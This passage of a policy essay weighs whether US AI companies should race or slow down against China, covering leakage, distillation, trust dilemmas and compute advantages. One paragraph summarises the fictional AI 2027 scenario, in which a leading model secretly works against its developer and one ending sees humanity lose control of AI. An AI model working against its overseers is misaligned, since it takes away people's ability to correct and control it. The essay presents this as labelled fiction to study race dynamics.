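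Holding models back also reduces revenue from customers, which helps pay for the leader's chips. A rough calculation suggests the delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose a company holds every model back for three months and as a result can afford 20% less compute. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, its research slows by about 11%. In the earlier example of a 7.5-month lead, the slower pace shortens the lead over the follower by about nine days, while the delay lengthens it by three months.

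If a company withholds a model while a competitor sells an equally good one, it loses customers for as long as it waits, and rivals distill from the competitor's model instead. Withholding therefore works best when all the leaders do it, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company with less certain income, or with shareholders who object, may not be able to do so for long.

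Withholding a model also hurts customers who could use it for defence, although giving some of them access reduces the loss. Using Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A general release would have helped more defenders, but it would also have given the model to distillers and attackers.

### When success provokes the rival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, by starting from assumptions that advocates of the race usually make. These are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman ask what a rational rival would then do about an American project.

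If the rival can steal the research or the weights, it keeps pace, and the United States has paid for both programs. If it can't, it faces a permanent military disadvantage and has reason to attack the US project before it is finished, by hacking or with conventional or even small nuclear weapons. Stricter security makes theft harder, but cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely could drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work at a few sites would make it easier to destroy in one strike.

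They see three ways out of this dilemma and find each one unconvincing. The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size shows up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might think it could win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

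This is a serious problem for Anthropic's plan in particular. The better governments get at stopping leaks, the more reason China has to attack. Some leakage might even be stabilizing, because a country that expects to have the same system in six months has less to fear from the country that builds it first.

The dilemma is less sharp if leakage is partial. A rival that gets half of each advance some months late is still behind, but not desperate. Attacking a nuclear power would also be extremely risky, and a government might prefer to live with its disadvantage. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but the players didn't face the consequences of a real war. The argument also depends on the advantage being decisive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improves armies gradually, rivals can keep rough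 parity through their own programs and advances that spread across borders. That would remove the reason for a pre-emptive strike and much of the reason for racing.

They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, then holding back is better when

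10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true for any p above 1/9. The result is sensitive to the value of racing alone. If that were 9, each country would need to be more than 50% sure of the other, and at 10 or above no amount of trust would be enough. Leakage lowers the value of racing alone, because the other country ends up with part of the advance. In this respect it makes mutual restraint easier.

Each country would still have to check on the other. In Gan's example, both sides can sustain a pause for about 19 months before deterring a secret breakout costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

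AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how theft could intensify a race. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and the company builds stronger models. China has less compute and its main developer stays behind, but by autumn the gap is only about two months. The American company then finds signs that its newest model is working against it, and officials hesitate to stop because their lead is so small.

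The scenario has two endings. In one, the officials keep racing and humanity loses control of AI. In the other, they halt the suspect model and give the company other American developers' chips to protect its lead. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that theft is likely, but it shows a consequence that the formal models omit: a leak can shrink the lead that was supposed to leave time for caution.

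### Whether the rival would get there anyway

The argument for racing that requires least from the leader is that restraint changes only who arrives first. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies. He hoped that export controls would give the United States enough of a lead to spend part of it on safety, for example six months out of two years, but added that this might prove futile. Six months of safety work would use up most or all of a lead of four to seven months.

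The premise is that the follower's own research is strong. *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes an observer in China who describes "quiet confidence" there that the country will build the data centers, chips and power supply it needs, and will not fall far behind even if it never catches up. One person's impression is weak evidence, and China's record of staying within months of the frontier comes from years when it had new American models to learn from.

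Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of the argument. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would then build it. But if much of China's progress comes from American advances, holding back would lower the 20% figure, and below 10% the same reasoning favors restraint.

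tilmanr and Schaeffer's post of 1 December 2026 is about exactly this dependence. They want American companies to slow down together even if China refuses a deal, so what matters to them is how the gap would change during the slowdown, rather than today's lag. They count what China achieves with its own compute, talent and data as homegrown. As US-derived they count distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers, the help Chinese developers get from using American models, and purchases of the practice environments in which developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning.

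Gan's simple equation can give a rough answer to their question. Suppose a leader and a follower both advance 1 point a month, with the follower 6 points behind, and the leader then drops to half speed. If the leader had stayed at full speed, the gap would have stayed at 6 points and the follower would have gained 24 points in two years.

| Leakage share before the slowdown | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Follower's gain in 24 months |
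|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 17.2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | Follower leads by 2.6 | 20.6 |

If the leakage share is 80%, the leader loses little time by slowing down. Its remaining 2.4-point lead is worth almost five months at the slower speed, and the follower has lost more than a third of its progress. At 20%, the follower barely slows down and passes the leader in month 16. The advice to race because China would get there anyway is therefore reasonable at 20% and poor at 80%. At 50%, the leader stays ahead for two years, but by so little that a modest surprise could erase the lead.

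The table assumes that the follower's effort and compute stay the same. Export controls matter a great deal because they limit that compute. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. A slowdown that lets the follower buy more chips, or leads it to spend more, could therefore fail even if leakage is high today.

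Badly timed restraint may also do harm. In Gan's simulations, domestic rules that slow development mostly in the final, fastest stretch reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one worldwide, because the follower keeps racing and catches up when AI is most dangerous. This is the best argument in Gan's work for keeping up speed at that stage, but it assumes that the follower will keep racing no matter what the leader does.

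Distillation deserves particular attention, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer, because its influence on Chinese models is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to fix. Reducing it before the leader slows down would immediately slow the follower somewhat. But more of the follower's remaining progress would then come from its own work, so slowing the leader would do less to slow the follower.

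In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei still says authoritarian states must not build AI first and that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause first and negotiate, and if China insisted on racing, he would continue as slowly as possible without losing the race.

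One of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A delay of that size could use up most of the current lead if China kept its full speed, but would use up much less if half or more of China's progress came from America.

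A rival has little reason to accept an agreement in which the leader promises to slow down but keeps its advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

Much the same argument goes on between American companies. A company that considers itself more careful than its competitors may want to lead so that the others follow its example. Amodei believes this works, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

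### What a copied model can do without chips

Copying a model does not give a follower the leader's capacity to run it. Every answer takes compute, and Epoch AI lists serving many users among the things that a chip shortage makes harder. This is why Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower, because each chip can run more capable AI workers.

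With nine times the compute, the United States could run nine copies of a model for every copy China runs, even if both had the same weights. Those copies could do AI research, staff companies or plan military operations. Parrack considers that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If three American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project.

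How much an advantage in chips protects the leader depends on what the leader fears. An economy or army that relies on millions of AI agents needs vast numbers of chips, so a follower with few chips would gain only part of the benefit of a copied model. But a group trying to break into a power company's network or design a pathogen might need only a few copies of the model. Anthropic warns that a government could put new AI skills in hacking or autonomous targeting to use within weeks.

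Mass surveillance, which Anthropic fears most from an authoritarian government, falls somewhere between. Suppose a state wanted a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people. V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token, so an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can read roughly 5,400 tokens a second. The state would need about 21,000 H100s, a quarter of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. A model ten times larger would need more than twice Horinger's capacity, which China could still supply from the chips Huawei has already sold. Interrogating people, following up leads and watching video would take much more computing power.

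For this purpose China would not need the newest American model either, since its own models can already read and classify text. Anthropic gives a related warning that a country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by adopting it faster. A compute lead can keep a rival from matching the leader's AI workforce, but it offers little protection against uses that need only a few copies of a model or a model from the previous year.
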